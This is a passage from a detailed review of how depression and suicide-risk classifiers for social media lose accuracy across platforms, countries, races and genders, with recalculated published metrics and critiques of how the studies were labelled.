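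The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On Twitter the models were right 41 to 46 per cent of the time, so a gap of more than 0.5 implies that their average confidence was at least 95 per cent. Pall and Yadav corrected most of this error with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant for each model and platform using a labelled tenth of the test set, 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets. Across all four models and both platforms, the mean error fell from 0.364 to 0.044. The AUC barely moved, because dividing every score by the same number lowers a model's confidence but hardly changes which posts it ranks highest.

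The same labelled posts helped more when used as training data. After three further passes over them, the models' AUC rose by 0.216 on average. BERT went from 0.642 to 0.819 on Reddit and from 0.598 to 0.770 on Twitter. One model's jump from 0.611 to 0.961 on Twitter raises the average gain, which is 0.197 without it. Each result comes from a single run.

For the fifth measure, Pall and Yadav estimated which ten words most influenced each model's output for each class, using 200 posts per platform. The Kaggle and Twitter lists had no words in common in 14 of 16 combinations of model and class. The Kaggle and Reddit lists had none in common in 8 combinations and at most three in the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because posts about different subjects contain different words however the model treats them, and two samples of 200 posts from the same platform might also produce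 different lists. The audit compares the overlap with that of random draws from a vocabulary of 50,265 word pieces, but almost any two samples of English would overlap more than random draws.

### How much of the audit's loss comes from the labels

The Reddit comments and tweets had labels for emotion but not for mental illness. Pall and Yadav counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment as depression, fear and nervousness as anxiety, and anger and annoyance as stress. There was no class for suicide. Under this scheme, a comment by someone disappointed with a film counts as depression, and a model that classifies it as normal has made an error.

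Pall and Yadav argue that the scheme can't have caused the loss, because AUC fell by similar amounts when they merged the three conditions into one class. But merging them doesn't address the film comment, which counts as mental illness either way. Two of their three alternative schemes also have identical figures for every model on both platforms, so the three provide only two distinct sets of results.

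The results for the fourth model, which is not in the table, suggest that the labels matter a great deal. Before its Kaggle training, this model was trained to recognise emotions in the same corpus of Reddit comments that supplied the test. After the Kaggle training, its AUC on those comments was still only 0.703. Further training on 625 of them with the new labels raised it to 0.925. The Kaggle training may have overwritten some of what the model had learned from Reddit, but the low score is probably better explained by a difference in how the Kaggle and test labels defined "depression".

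If so, some of the 0.216 gain came from teaching the models that sadness now counted as depression, and the gain isn't a good estimate of how much a few hundred labelled posts can help on a new platform. The model with the largest gain had already trained on emotion labels before the experiment, so it may have needed to learn little more than the new label names.

The datasets differed in more than their labels. Depression made up 57 per cent of the Kaggle posts, 7 per cent of the Reddit comments and 30 per cent of the tweets. Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, Reddit comments 14 and tweets 19. The models processed only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, which truncated 59 per cent of the Kaggle test posts. The Reddit comments don't resemble the long posts in r/SuicideWatch. The Kaggle collection also combines posts from several platforms, so the audit doesn't isolate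 the effect of moving from one platform to another.

### Smaller losses on suicidal tweets

Performance dropped much less in *Online suicide ideation detection (OnSIDe)*, which trained a suicide-risk classifier on SDD and then ran it on 9,119 tweets, 5,121 of them labelled as showing suicidal intent. Accuracy fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether OnSIDe's errors were missed suicidal tweets or false alarms. The published scores for Twitter appear to be averages weighted by class size, and only one set of counts fits them all. OnSIDe must have flagged about 3,940 of the suicidal tweets and about 300 of the 3,998 other tweets.

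| Test data | Suicidal posts missed | Other posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 9% | 5% |
| Twitter | 23% | 7% |

The false-alarm rate rose slightly, but the classifier's miss rate for suicidal posts more than doubled. A moderator who saw only the classifier's alerts would notice little wrong.

A quirk of data preparation may have helped it transfer. The developers found 55,849 occurrences of filler words such as "hmmm" and "huh" and removed them, but the dataset shrank by 56,099 posts, so they seem to have deleted whole posts that contained a filler. About 41 per cent of the suicidal posts disappeared, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Because long posts are more likely to contain a filler, this would have weakened the link between length and suicide in SDD, a link that is useless on Twitter, where every post is short.

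A second classifier, built to read long documents, was trained on the psychiatrists' ratings in the C-SSRS set and a Reddit depression dataset, which are very different labels from OnSIDe's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on at-risk cases and its accuracy on other cases, was 0.89 on 279 held-out examples. On Twitter, with no further training, it was 0.85, with an AUC of 0.92. These seem to be the same tweets OnSIDe was tested on, since the description and the count of 9,119 both match. OnSIDe's balanced accuracy on them, calculated from the counts above, was also 0.85. Because the two classifiers were trained so differently, their matching scores may reflect the tweets as much as the classifiers.

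The tweets do seem easy to sort. *Suicidal Intention Detection in Tweets Using BERT-Based Transformers* (Mitra, 2022) compared five language models on the task. According to OnSIDe, the best of them, trained on these tweets, was right 95.4 per cent of the time. OnSIDe's developers downloaded the labelled tweets from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and do not say who assigned the labels or by what rules. If someone collected the suicidal tweets by searching for phrases such as "want to die", a classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch would recognise them easily but could still miss a Twitter user who only hints at suicidal thoughts. The two good results on Twitter come from the same tweets, with labels of unknown quality, so they are not evidence that either classifier can find people at risk among ordinary users.

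### The same platform with a different label

*A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* describes SAIPH, a suicide-risk classifier for Twitter that was tested on the same platform but with a different label. Neural networks score tweets for themes such as hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden, and a second model combines the scores into a risk estimate. The training labels came from people's mentions of suicidal thoughts on Twitter. In a separate group of users, SAIPH had an AUC of 0.88 for distinguishing those who later mentioned such thoughts from those who didn't.

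*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, 2024) compared SAIPH's scores with people's answers to a question about suicidal thoughts in the past week. The participants were 159 students at Carleton University in Ottawa and 307 people from a Canadian survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, all of whom had agreed to let the researchers analyse their tweets. Such answers are better evidence than a tweet because they don't depend on a person's willingness to write about suicide in public.

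The scores were only modestly related to the answers. In both groups, the relation depended on how often a person tweeted and was clearest in those who tweeted more. It was statistically significant in both when Kaminsky averaged the scores over windows of 12 to 16 days before the survey (P = .01 and .03 at 12 days). In the pandemic group, windows of 2 to 11 days showed no reliable relation. Kaminsky tried many windows without correcting for the number of tests. Neighbouring windows also share most of their tweets, so several significant results in a row are little more evidence than one. Finding the relation over the same windows in two separate groups is somewhat more convincing.

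Among people who answered the survey repeatedly, changes in SAIPH's score over two weeks or less correlated with changes in their answers (r = 0.27, P = .04). The scores were also associated with perceived stress but not with depression or anxiety, so SAIPH may respond partly to general strain. Too few people in either group reported serious suicidal thoughts to estimate AUC reliably, and Kaminsky advises caution about the high values he obtained. The two studies therefore don't show how far SAIPH's AUC falls. Still, a classifier can predict well what people will tweet about suicide but be only loosely related to what similar people say in a survey, even when the platform stays the same.

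### Why some losses are large and others small

How much two platforms differ does not reliably predict how much a classifier's performance will drop between them. The long-document classifier was trained only on Reddit data, yet it scored lower on a set of 7,731 Reddit posts about depression (0.78) than on the suicidal tweets (0.85). The two public classifiers that Dzafic and colleagues tested fell from near-perfect scores to almost chance within Reddit.

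The comparison posts probably matter more. If the posts that a classifier must tell from suicidal ones are of two kinds,

AUC = (share of ordinary posts × AUC against ordinary posts) + (share of distressed posts × AUC against distressed posts)

A classifier that detects only general distress might have an AUC of 0.95 against ordinary chat and 0.5 against posts by distressed people who aren't suicidal. If half of the comparison posts express distress and the rest are ordinary chat, its AUC is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.73, compared with 0.95 against chat alone, even though neither the platform nor the suicidal posts have changed. If the other posts among the 9,119 tweets are everyday talk, as they are in SDD, OnSIDe didn't have to distinguish suicidal people from unhappy ones in either dataset, so its small loss is to be expected.

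A change in what the positive label means can hurt performance at least as much, as in the audit, where the label changed from depression to sadness. One way to limit this is to base a model's predictions on symptoms rather than on whatever words happen to separate two groups. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* did this with the nine symptom groups of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and found that the model transferred better to new data, possibly because it had fewer shortcuts to rely on. The study tested depression detection, and suicidal thoughts are only one of the nine symptom groups.

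Isolating the effect of the platform on suicide-risk classifiers would require the same trained raters to label Reddit posts and tweets by the same rules, with similar comparison posts in both sets. A researcher could then train one model on each set, test both models on both sets, and cut the Reddit posts to the length of a tweet to see how much of any remaining drop in performance is due to length.

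## English-speaking users in other countries

A classifier can also fail when the platform and language stay the same and only the country changes. People in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa often use English for business or government, and many post in it on the same sites as Americans. But they may use different words to describe distress, or write about the most painful things in another language. Researchers have measured these differences mainly for depression and much less for suicide risk.

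### How people describe distress

Many depressed people go to a doctor about physical symptoms. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) cites a comparison in which 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with physical symptoms of depression, versus 13 per cent of white Australians.

The size of such differences depends on how the doctor asks. *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, 2018) describes research in which Chinese patients tended to volunteer physical symptoms in answer to an open question, but reported more psychological symptoms in a structured interview. A classifier has only what people volunteer, so it is likely to miss feelings that an interviewer would uncover.

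People in India, Malaysia and the Philippines often express distress in physical or religious terms, and talk about stress where an American might name a disorder, according to research reviewed in *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums* (Pendse, Niederhoffer and Sharma, 2019). In north India, "tension" is a common word for distress. A post such as "too much tension, only God can help me now" (an invented example) contains no diagnosis or mention of death, and American training data will include few posts like it.

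Concept shift also occurs when familiar words have different meanings in another country. In the Indian state of Kerala, for example, people use the English word "depression" for a wide range of illnesses.

### Why people hold back

The usual explanation for the emphasis on physical symptoms is stigma, since a headache is safer to admit to than a mental illness. According to Bucur and colleagues, people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, also tend to disclose less about themselves online. Cultures can't always be ranked simply by how much people disclose, though, since Koreans share personal information less often than Americans but in more depth.

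The law can make disclosing a suicide attempt riskier. Section 327 of Nigeria's Criminal Code made attempted suicide punishable by up to a year in prison throughout the 2010s. "I attempted suicide" is one of the phrases researchers search for when they collect data, and a Nigerian who posted it under their own name was admitting to a crime. It is unknown how many people this deterred from posting.

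### Measured differences online

*Gender and Cross-Cultural Differences in Social Media Disclosures of Mental Illness* (De Choudhury, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compared Twitter users in the United States and Britain with users in India and South Africa. All had apparently disclosed depression, another mental illness or suicidal thoughts. According to a summary by Loveys and colleagues, the Indian and South African users expressed more positive emotion and less sadness, anger and anxiety. They also wrote more about shame and less about health, isolation, death and self-destruction.

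De Choudhury's team probably missed part of the difference because of how they found these users. As they describe in *Big Data and the Well-Being of Women and Girls* (Vaitla, Bosco and colleagues, 2017), they began with English tweets from March 2015 that contained any of 14 phrases, nine of them about suicide, such as "I want to end my life". To remove jokes and exaggerations, they kept only users whose language resembled posts in r/depression, r/mentalhealth and r/SuicideWatch. Either step could exclude an Indian user who disclosed suicidal thoughts in a way unfamiliar on Reddit, so the study compares Western users with the Indians and South Africans who write most like them.

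*Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media* (Rai, Shelat and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,200 Indian users of Reddit mental health forums, including r/SuicideWatch, with 1,200 users from other countries, about 95 per cent of them Western. The two groups were matched on estimated age and gender. The Indian users more often asked for advice and wrote about exams, college and family. The Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and drugs, and the link with words such as "I" and "me" was three times as strong in their group. Heavy use of "I" is one of the best-known signs of depression in English text, so a classifier that relies on it may give Indian users lower risk scores.

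Rai and colleagues also found a group of words that tended to occur together, including "life", "parents", "hate" and "die", which they interpret as negative or suicidal thoughts. Both groups used these words, but the association was stronger for the Western users. This is one of the few results that bear directly on suicide, though it concerns how often people write such things. The study did not measure who was at risk.

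In the same study, words about pain and sickness were more strongly associated with the Western group, the reverse of what the research on patients would predict. The Indian users were about 25 on average and wrote mostly in English, so they may have little in common with the patients in that research. Adding headaches and stomach aches to a classifier's warning signs for India might therefore do little to improve its performance on Reddit.

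Rai and colleagues could also identify the Indian mental health group from word use with an AUC of 0.85, but their selection method inflates this figure. They confirmed where people lived with a program that infers location partly from word choice, and dropped anyone it did not place in India. This removed many of the Indians who wrote like people elsewhere.

Loveys and colleagues made a similar comparison inside the United States, using 1,593 people who came to the support site 7 Cups of Tea because of depression. White users mentioned death or self-destruction more than Asian, Black or Hispanic users did, and Asian users expressed less negative emotion. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, and one group had only 92 people. As in the Twitter study, explicit talk of death, which matters for suicide detection, seems to be more common among white and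 Western users.

### Whether users adopt the forum's language

Pendse and colleagues tested whether people on an international forum pick up its vocabulary over time, which would shrink the problem without intervention. They studied Talklife, a peer-support platform where most users come from Western English-speaking countries. Their data included 10,532 Indian users and smaller groups from Malaysia and the Philippines. Users from these three countries used fewer clinical terms than the general sample, and their use did not rise over time.

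The researchers had expected an increase, because some theories predict that people exposed to Western psychiatric terms will adopt them. They found the same pattern on 7 Cups of Tea, with 6,055 Indian and 18,581 American users. Their broad list of clinical terms includes "night", from "night terrors", and "sleep", from "sleep disorders", so it could miss a change in a few specific words. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that experienced Indian users will start writing like Americans.

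### The same forum in different countries

Pruksachatkun, Pendse and Sharma (2019), in *Moments of Change*, came close to isolating the effect of country by keeping the platform, the task and the amount of training data the same. They used Talklife threads containing words linked to distress, such as "suicide" and "cut", and built models to detect when the person who started a thread began to feel better. They trained one model on 475 threads started by Indians and another on 475 started by people elsewhere, then tested each on 62 threads from each group.

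| Task and training data | AUC on Indian threads | AUC on other threads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole thread, Indian training data | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Whole thread, other training data | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Next post, Indian training data | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Next post, other training data | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The second task was to predict from the earlier posts whether the next one would show an improvement. Models trained on one group did little better than guessing when tested on the other. Models trained on Indian users' threads also failed on everyone else's, so the Indian threads were not simply harder to classify.

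The labels may account for some of this loss. Pruksachatkun and colleagues identified improvement by searching for phrases such as "I feel much better now" and "You have a point", which appeared in about 30 per cent of the other threads but only 1 per cent of the Indian ones. Indians are unlikely to have felt better so much less often, and may instead have expressed relief or gratitude in ways that the search missed. If so, the models learned to predict a fairly Western way of responding to support.

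A simpler model, which used only changes in how the person felt about the topics they had raised, transferred better. Its AUC on the next-post task was 0.70 for Indian threads and 0.72 for the others, and it was still 0.66 and 0.67 when the model was trained on one group and tested on the other. The more complex models did much better than the simpler one on threads like those they had trained on, but worse on the rest. Like the symptom-based depression models that transferred better between datasets, the simpler model probably learned fewer patterns specific to its training data.

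### Depression classifiers in seven countries

Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested depression classifiers on English-language Twitter users in seven countries. They searched tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases taken from De Choudhury's study, including "I want to die" and "I attempted suicide", and assigned each user to the country where most of their geotagged tweets came from. This produced 16,112 candidates. Two annotators reviewed 1,556 of them, including all those from the four poorer countries, and judged 267 to be sincere. A typical rejected post came from a football fan who was "depressed" about a defeat.

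The test set also has 264 control users who had not used the search phrases. The researchers call the 267 users depressed, but their rules also allowed people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The study therefore includes some suicidal users, but the researchers do not report separate results for them.

They trained logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted word counts, and MentalLongformer, a language model designed for long texts about mental health, on each of two older Twitter datasets. The CLPsych training set had 327 depressed users and 570 controls, and the Multi-Task Learning (MTL) training set had 1,520 of each. The table shows each model's recall.

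| Country (depressed users) | Logistic regression, CLPsych | Logistic regression, MTL | MentalLongformer, CLPsych | MentalLongformer, MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (64) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| United Kingdom (45) | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Australia (31) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Philippines (58) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| South Africa (35) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
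| India (19) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Nigeria (15) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Abdelkadir and colleagues group the first three countries as the Global North and the other four as the Global South, following a United Nations classification. MentalLongformer trained on MTL had the highest recall in both regions, 0.90 in the North and 0.48 in the South. Trained on CLPsych, the same model had recalls of 0.45 and 0.17. Logistic regression had recalls of 0.76 and 0.17 when trained on MTL. Its published regional recalls when trained on CLPsych are 0.47 and 0.17, but these don't match the country results, which imply about 0.55 and 0.34.

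Three of the models performed poorly on users from India, but the best one found 13 of the 19 depressed Indians and had a higher F1 for India (0.70) than for the United States (0.64). The paper's text omits this exception and describes all the models as performing poorly on users from Nigeria and India.

The best model's recall also varied among the Southern countries. It found 25 of 35 depressed South Africans but 18 of 58 depressed Filipinos, who make up almost half of the Southern sample. Without the Filipinos, its Southern recall would be 0.62. Abdelkadir and colleagues report no significant difference among the four Southern countries (p = 0.39), but they don't say which model they tested. For the best model, a chi-squared test on the counts implied by its recalls gives p < 0.001.

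### False alarms behind the recall gap

A model that flags more people will find more of the depressed ones, even if it is no better at recognising depression. Abdelkadir and colleagues report recall and F1 but not how many controls each model flagged. The missing number can be estimated from the other two. Rearranged, the formula for F1 becomes

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

For the best model, this gives

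North: 0.68 × 0.90 / (1.80 − 0.68) = 0.55

South: 0.56 × 0.48 / (0.96 − 0.56) = 0.67

When the model flagged a Southern user, it was more likely to be right. If each region had as many controls as depressed users, the share of controls it flagged is

share of controls flagged = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This comes to about 75 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each country, again assuming equal numbers.

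| Country | Recall | F1 | Controls flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.64 | 79% |
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Australia | 0.93 | 0.69 | 77% |
| South Africa | 0.71 | 0.67 | 41% |
| India | 0.68 | 0.70 | 26% |
| Nigeria | 0.33 | 0.45 | 14% |
| Philippines | 0.31 | 0.43 | 13% |

The model flagged 84 per cent of depressed Americans but also about 79 per cent of American controls, so it barely distinguished between them. It separated the two groups best in India. Flagging every user would give an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the model's 0.68 in the North.

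Part of the recall gap, and maybe most of it, therefore arises because the model flags Northerners more readily, whether or not they are depressed. If the scores of depressed and control users follow bell curves of equal width, the estimated rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.67 in the North and 0.68 in the South. A lower threshold for Southern users would then narrow the gap but produce more false alarms.

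These estimates depend on two assumptions. The first, which is almost certainly true, is that the published F1 is for the depressed class. One model's F1 for Nigeria was only 0.12, and an average over both classes could not be that low unless the model had also misclassified nearly all the controls.

The second assumption, that the two regions had equal numbers of controls, is less secure. The researchers drew 264 controls from the same countries as the 267 depressed users, but the paper gives no count for each country. Outsiders can't easily check, because the page for GroupLens' *Twitter Cross-Cultural Depression Dataset 2024* (2024) says that the university was still looking for a way to release the data without identifying people. But only an extreme imbalance would overturn the result, since about 206 of the 264 controls would have to be Northern for the model to have flagged the same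 share of controls in both regions.

The picture is different for MentalLongformer trained on CLPsych. Its F1 was 0.58 in the North and 0.28 in the South, so

North: 0.58 × 0.45 / (0.90 − 0.58) = 0.82

South: 0.28 × 0.17 / (0.34 − 0.28) = 0.79

For this model, the South looks slightly worse on precision and much worse on recall. With equal numbers of controls, the model flagged about 10 per cent of them in the North and 4 per cent in the South. That difference is too small to explain much of the gap in recall. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUC is about 0.79 in the North and 0.70 in the South. The Southern estimates are uncertain because the denominator is so small that rounding in the published scores allows a precision anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Even so, this model probably was worse at recognising depression in Southern users, whereas the best model may only have given them lower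 scores.

### Code-mixing in English-language accounts

Abdelkadir and colleagues included only users with at least 20 English posts, but many accounts also contained other languages. They quote a Filipino user's post that begins in English, describing feelings of being worthless and "dead inside", and ends in Tagalog with a wish for a very long holiday. The model misclassified this user. They found similar mixing among Nigerian users, but none in the three Northern countries.

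Logistic regression handles such posts badly because it ignores everything except 7,000 words and phrases chosen from its training data. If the training data contain almost no Tagalog, the second half of the Filipino user's post will have almost no effect on the score. MentalLongformer breaks unfamiliar words into fragments instead of dropping them, but it will have learned little about what those fragments mean together.

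The language people choose can also depend on the topic. Bucur and colleagues cite research showing that non-native English speakers tend to use their first language for more intimate posts, which contain more negative disclosures. A filter that keeps only English posts would then remove some of the strongest evidence of distress. A classifier might correctly label the remaining posts as harmless and still miss the user's distress.

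Abdelkadir and colleagues didn't compare users who mix languages with users from the same country who don't, so it isn't known how much of the recall gap comes from code-mixing. They also noticed differences within English, with "God" among the most common words of Nigerian and Indian users, and "work", "day" and "time" ranking high in the Northern countries. Nobody tested whether these words changed the models' predictions.

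### People the searches never found

The study included only 15 depressed Nigerians, so each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points of recall. The best model found five, which is compatible with a true recall between about 0.15 and 0.58. For the 19 Indians, the range is about 0.46 to 0.85. The ranges overlap, so the study can't establish that the model works better in India than in Nigeria.

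The search phrases are a more serious limitation because a larger sample collected in the same way would have the same problem. Everyone in the depressed group had posted something like "I am depressed" or "I want to die" publicly in English with their location attached, and only about 1 per cent of tweets are geotagged. Someone in Lagos who asked followers to pray for them, or someone in Manila who wrote about wanting to die only in Tagalog, would not be in the data. Abdelkadir and colleagues acknowledge that people in different countries may use other phrases. If the missed users' other tweets are also less like the training data, recall among all depressed users in these countries is lower than the study found.

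## Race and gender within one country

A classifier can also work better for some racial groups or genders than for others within the same country and language. One possible reason is that the training data contain few people from a group, so the classifier learns little about how they write. Another is that distress shows up differently or less clearly in a group's writing, which would make the classifier less accurate for that group even with plenty of examples.

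Researchers can distinguish these causes by training one model on each group, with equal amounts of text, and testing both on both groups. If scarce training data were the only cause, all four scores should be about the same. If the signs of distress differ but are equally strong, each model should do well on its own group and badly on the other. If the signs are fainter in one group, both models should do badly on that group. Researchers have run this experiment for depression, but apparently not for suicide risk.

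### Depression in Black and white Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white. All had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. The groups had the same mix of ages and genders, and about three quarters of participants were women. The average score was 7.4 out of 27, which indicates mild depression. The groups also wrote similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black users and 14,300 for white users.

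White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black users showed no such link. Use of these words varied about as much among Black users as among white users, so a lack of variation can't explain the difference. Black users also used these words more overall, so a model that learned from white users to associate this wording with depression would tend to give Black users higher scores whether or not they were depressed.

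The researchers also examined 23 groups of words for negative emotions, all of which were related to depression severity in the full sample. For five of them, including words about self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging, the relation held only among white users. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race, so the two groups' language of depression may overlap considerably.

They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from words, short phrases, LIWC categories and 2,000 topics. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for users who were not in the training data.

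| Training data | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The model trained on white users accounts for 15 per cent of the variation among white users, and neither model accounts for as much as 2 per cent among Black users.

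The last figure, 0.126, matters most because it suggests that scarcity in the training data is not Black users' only disadvantage. If it were, a model trained entirely on Black users should have come close to 0.392 on them, but it did no better than the model trained on white users. This result would be expected if the signs were fainter in Black users' posts. The signs probably differ as well, because on white users the model trained on Black users reached only about half the correlation of the model trained on white users.

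With 434 people in each group, the margin of error on these correlations is roughly 0.09 either way. The gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be chance, but the one between 0.204 and 0.126 could be. The results were similar with BERT embeddings. The model trained on white users scored 0.347 on white users and 0.104 on Black users. The model trained on Black users scored 0.161 on white users and 0.058 on Black users, and the 0.058 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

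### Why training on Black users didn't help

In an interview with Penn Today, Rai suggested that a model may need more data to learn the patterns of depression in Black people than in white people. Each model learned from about 350 people at a time and used thousands of words and topics as inputs. Weak cues take more examples to find than strong ones, so data from several thousand Black users might reveal signs that data from 350 did not. If this is right, a model trained on equal numbers from each group would still be less accurate for Black users.

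Alternatively, depression may show up in markers the study did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. But the models already had the common words and phrases, and BERT also uses context, so they are unlikely to have missed a strong and frequent sign in the text. A text classifier could not use signs in someone's voice.

Rai also suggested that stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. The study covered only Facebook, where posts often reach relatives and colleagues, so it can't show whether the same people write differently in an anonymous forum.

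The questionnaire could also be at fault. If the PHQ-9 measured depression less accurately in Black people, the correlation would fall even if their language were just as revealing. For random errors,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For this alone to reduce 0.392 to 0.132, the questionnaire's reliability among Black users would have to be (0.132 / 0.392)² = 0.11 times its reliability among white users. If it were 0.85 for white users, it would be only about 0.10 for Black users, which is almost pure noise. Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 worked similarly across racial groups, so the questionnaire probably explains little of the gap.

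The researchers say they ruled out other variables by matching people, but they matched only on age and gender. Income, education and region also affect how people write, and may account for some of the apparent effect of race.

### Depression classifiers on Twitter

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* examined versions of the two Twitter datasets that Abdelkadir and colleagues later used for training. CLPsych had 475 depressed users and Multi-Task Learning had 1,400, each with an equal number of controls. Neither dataset recorded race, so Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze used a program that infers race from the words in a person's tweets. This program was 82 per cent accurate in tests, and a similar one for gender was 83 per cent accurate. The researchers kept only users for whom the programs' confidence was above 95 per cent.

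The researchers combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group, people of colour, because there were so few of them. The training portion of CLPsych had no Hispanic men. The table shows the F1 scores of logistic regression models trained and tested within each dataset.

| Group | CLPsych | Multi-Task Learning |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
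| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, the model did badly on women of colour in one dataset and on men of colour in the other. In each case it did about as well on the other group of colour as on white users, or better. These results are less consistent than the study's conclusion that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour in general. The model's score of 0.91 for women of colour in the larger dataset would also be hard to explain if they expressed depression in ways that a classifier can't detect.

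A few unusual people in a very small group are a more likely cause. The published margins of error are narrow (±0.013 for the 0.41), but they appear to describe the average over 100 resampled training sets. More resampling would narrow them further, even though the number of women of colour in the data would stay the same.

F1 also depends on the share of people in a group who are depressed. In CLPsych, controls match depressed users on age and gender but not race, so this share may vary between racial groups. A classifier with a recall of 0.75 that wrongly flags a quarter of controls has an F1 of 0.75 if half the group is depressed, and 0.38 if a tenth is. The researchers also compared the groups' error rates, which don't depend on this share, and found average differences of 0.21 to 0.25 in CLPsych and 0.13 to 0.18 in Multi-Task Learning, though chance alone would produce some difference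 in very small groups.

Whether some groups appear scarce depends on how the researchers guessed race. For 622 CLPsych users, they could use names as well as tweets. They found Black users over-represented and white users under-represented when they used names, but white users over-represented when they used tweets. Hispanic users were under-represented by both methods. Guessing race from tweets also favours people whose writing matches the patterns the program uses to identify their group.

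### Pronouns and gender

The Twitter data partly support the finding about "I". In CLPsych, depressed people of colour did not use first-person pronouns noticeably more than controls did, and the same was true of men of colour in Multi-Task Learning. But Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together, which could hide a rise in "I", because people with more severe depression in the Facebook study used "I" more and "we" less. Men of colour in CLPsych did not show the increase in pronoun use, yet the F1 for them was still 0.76, so its absence can't fully explain the models' failures.

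Women on Twitter generally used first-person pronouns more than men, whether or not they were depressed. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports the same difference between girls and boys who contacted a counselling service. But a meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman, described in *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, suggests that the link between using "I" and depression is weak but equally present in both genders.

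These findings are compatible, since depression may raise the use of "I" by the same amount in women and men, but from a higher starting point in women. A classifier that relied on this cue and used one threshold for everyone would then wrongly flag more women and miss more depressed men.

### What more data and balancing changed

To test whether models do worse on people of colour because there is less data on them, Aguirre and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of users from each group, then gradually added more. With equal numbers, the models still made more errors on people of colour. But results for people of colour kept improving even after the team had included every available user of colour and was adding only white users, so some signs of depression must be common to both groups.

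The researchers also rebalanced the Multi-Task Learning data, either to match the expected mix of depressed American Twitter users or to make the groups equal in size. The table shows F1 scores. The middle column uses one of two estimates of the American mix; the other gave almost identical results.

| Group | Original data | Matched to US estimates | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
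| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With the American mix, the gap between white men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.18, as men of colour gained 0.11 and white men lost 0.09. With equal groups, the gap shrank to 0.20, mostly because the classifier got worse for white men, who lost 0.15, while men of colour gained only 0.03. There were no new users to add, so balancing the groups presumably meant training on fewer people.

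### What the misclassified users wrote about

Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for topics associated with the models' errors. They sorted the words in each dataset into 50 topics and calculated, for each demographic group, what share of the talk about each topic came from users the model had misclassified.

Among women of colour in CLPsych, misclassified users accounted for 58 per cent of the use of a topic made up of African American English, compared with 10 per cent among men of colour. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the data contain too few examples of this dialect and that the model is too sensitive to it. However, among the same women, misclassified users accounted for a larger share of talk about the boy band One Direction (84 per cent) and the singer Justin Bieber (71 per cent), so the errors were not especially tied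 to dialect.

In the other dataset, Multi-Task Learning, One Direction happened to be popular among depressed users, though pop stars have nothing to do with mental health. Among men of colour, depressed users produced more than 99 per cent of the talk about the band, and misclassified users produced 95 per cent. If both figures cover the same people, the model was mostly missing depressed fans rather than wrongly flagging healthy ones. Men of colour were the smallest group in the dataset, so one or two avid fans could account for this pattern.

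Aguirre and Dredze also found African American English and Arabic in the tweets of users labelled as white women. They take this as a sign that some race labels are wrong, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

### Depression in interview transcripts

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) had better information about race because it used recorded details of 189 clinical interview participants. The researchers trained Mental-RoBERTa, a language model adapted to mental health text, to identify depression from the interview transcripts. The depression labels came from the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

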